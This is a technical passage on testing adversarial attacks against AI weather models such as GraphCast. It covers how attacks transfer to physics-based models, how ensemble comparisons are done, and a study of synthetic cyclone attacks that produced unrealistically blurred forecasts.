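An attack normally loses some strength when it is transferred from one model to another, even if both models are good. If a small perturbation is aligned with the first model's gradient and the second model's gradient is equally strong, the effect in the second model is the effect in the first multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. That cosine is only 0.64 for the two good gradients in the earlier example. With five million inputs, even a cosine of 0.25 would leave the attack hundreds of times more effective than white noise of the same size typically is. The result in the second model should therefore be compared with the controls as well as with the original attack.

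A perturbation can also fail in a second model because the weather there is in a slightly different place. If a storm is 250 km from its position in the first model, a pattern with a wavelength of 1,000 km is a quarter of a wave out of phase and may lose all of its first-order effect. This becomes more likely as the forecasts diverge, so the comparison is fairest over the first day or two.

Converting the perturbation can weaken it too. A hydrostatic model discards changes made only to geopotential, so it cannot be used to test an attack that depends on them. Testing the balanced part separately, as in the Canadian study, would reveal such an attack.

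In a physics-based model, even a harmless perturbation soon changes the details of the forecast through the butterfly effect. A single pair of runs may therefore show a large difference at the target that has nothing to do with the attack. The solution is to run two ensembles, one with the perturbation and one without, and compare their averages. If individual forecasts of the wind at the target scatter by 3 metres per second, two independent ensembles of 50 members determine the average effect with a standard error of

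$$3\sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} = 0.6$$

metres per second. This is precise enough to test an attack that claims to raise the wind by 30.

The physics-based model may also be wrong. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable for questions about error growth, because the learned models contradicted each other and were physically inconsistent. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a numerical model does not by itself show that a learned model is wrong, since much of what meteorologists believe about the growth of small errors comes from numerical models with known faults. A physics-based model's failure to reproduce the attack is stronger evidence against the learned model if several physics-based models agree and the forecast difference also has an unphysical structure, such as persistent imbalance.

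It also helps to repeat the optimization in the second model under the same limits. If this produces a different perturbation with a similar effect, both models share the vulnerability, even though the original pattern was specific to the first.

### Cyclone attacks at quarter-degree resolution

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026), a conference abstract, is one of the few studies to examine the forecast that an attack produces. It describes attacks on the operational version of GraphCast, at 0.25° resolution, to generate synthetic tropical cyclones. Standard attacks could control the storms' tracks, but the forecasts had unrealistic gradients of temperature, geopotential and wind.

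The attacked forecasts were too smooth rather than noisy. GraphCast already blurs its forecasts because its training penalizes a misplaced sharp feature more than a faint one, and the attacks made the blurring worse. They also blurred the forecasts of a version of GraphCast that other researchers had fine-tuned to preserve fine scales, which it normally represents much better than the original does. This suggests that the original training loss was not the only cause.

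A blurred forecast does not show that the perturbation was smooth, because a network that damps fine-scale noise can turn a rough input into a smooth output. It also does not prove that the perturbation was unphysical. An attack that pushes a storm onto an unlikely track may make the forecast more uncertain, and training on squared error leads a model to produce blurrier forecasts when uncertainty is higher. Running the random controls would help in interpreting the blur, particularly those that happen to displace the storm by a similar distance.

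The abstract gives no figures for the loss of sharpness and does not describe the limits on the perturbations, so it is hard to tell how far the forecasts departed from GraphCast's usual blurring. Froelich and Engelke propose using research on neural networks' bias towards large-scale patterns to reduce the problem, but they do not report whether this worked.

Their result does show that success in moving a storm's track, the measure used for Cyc-Attack, is a poor test of realism, because a badly blurred storm can still have the pressure minimum and warm core that the tracking program detects.
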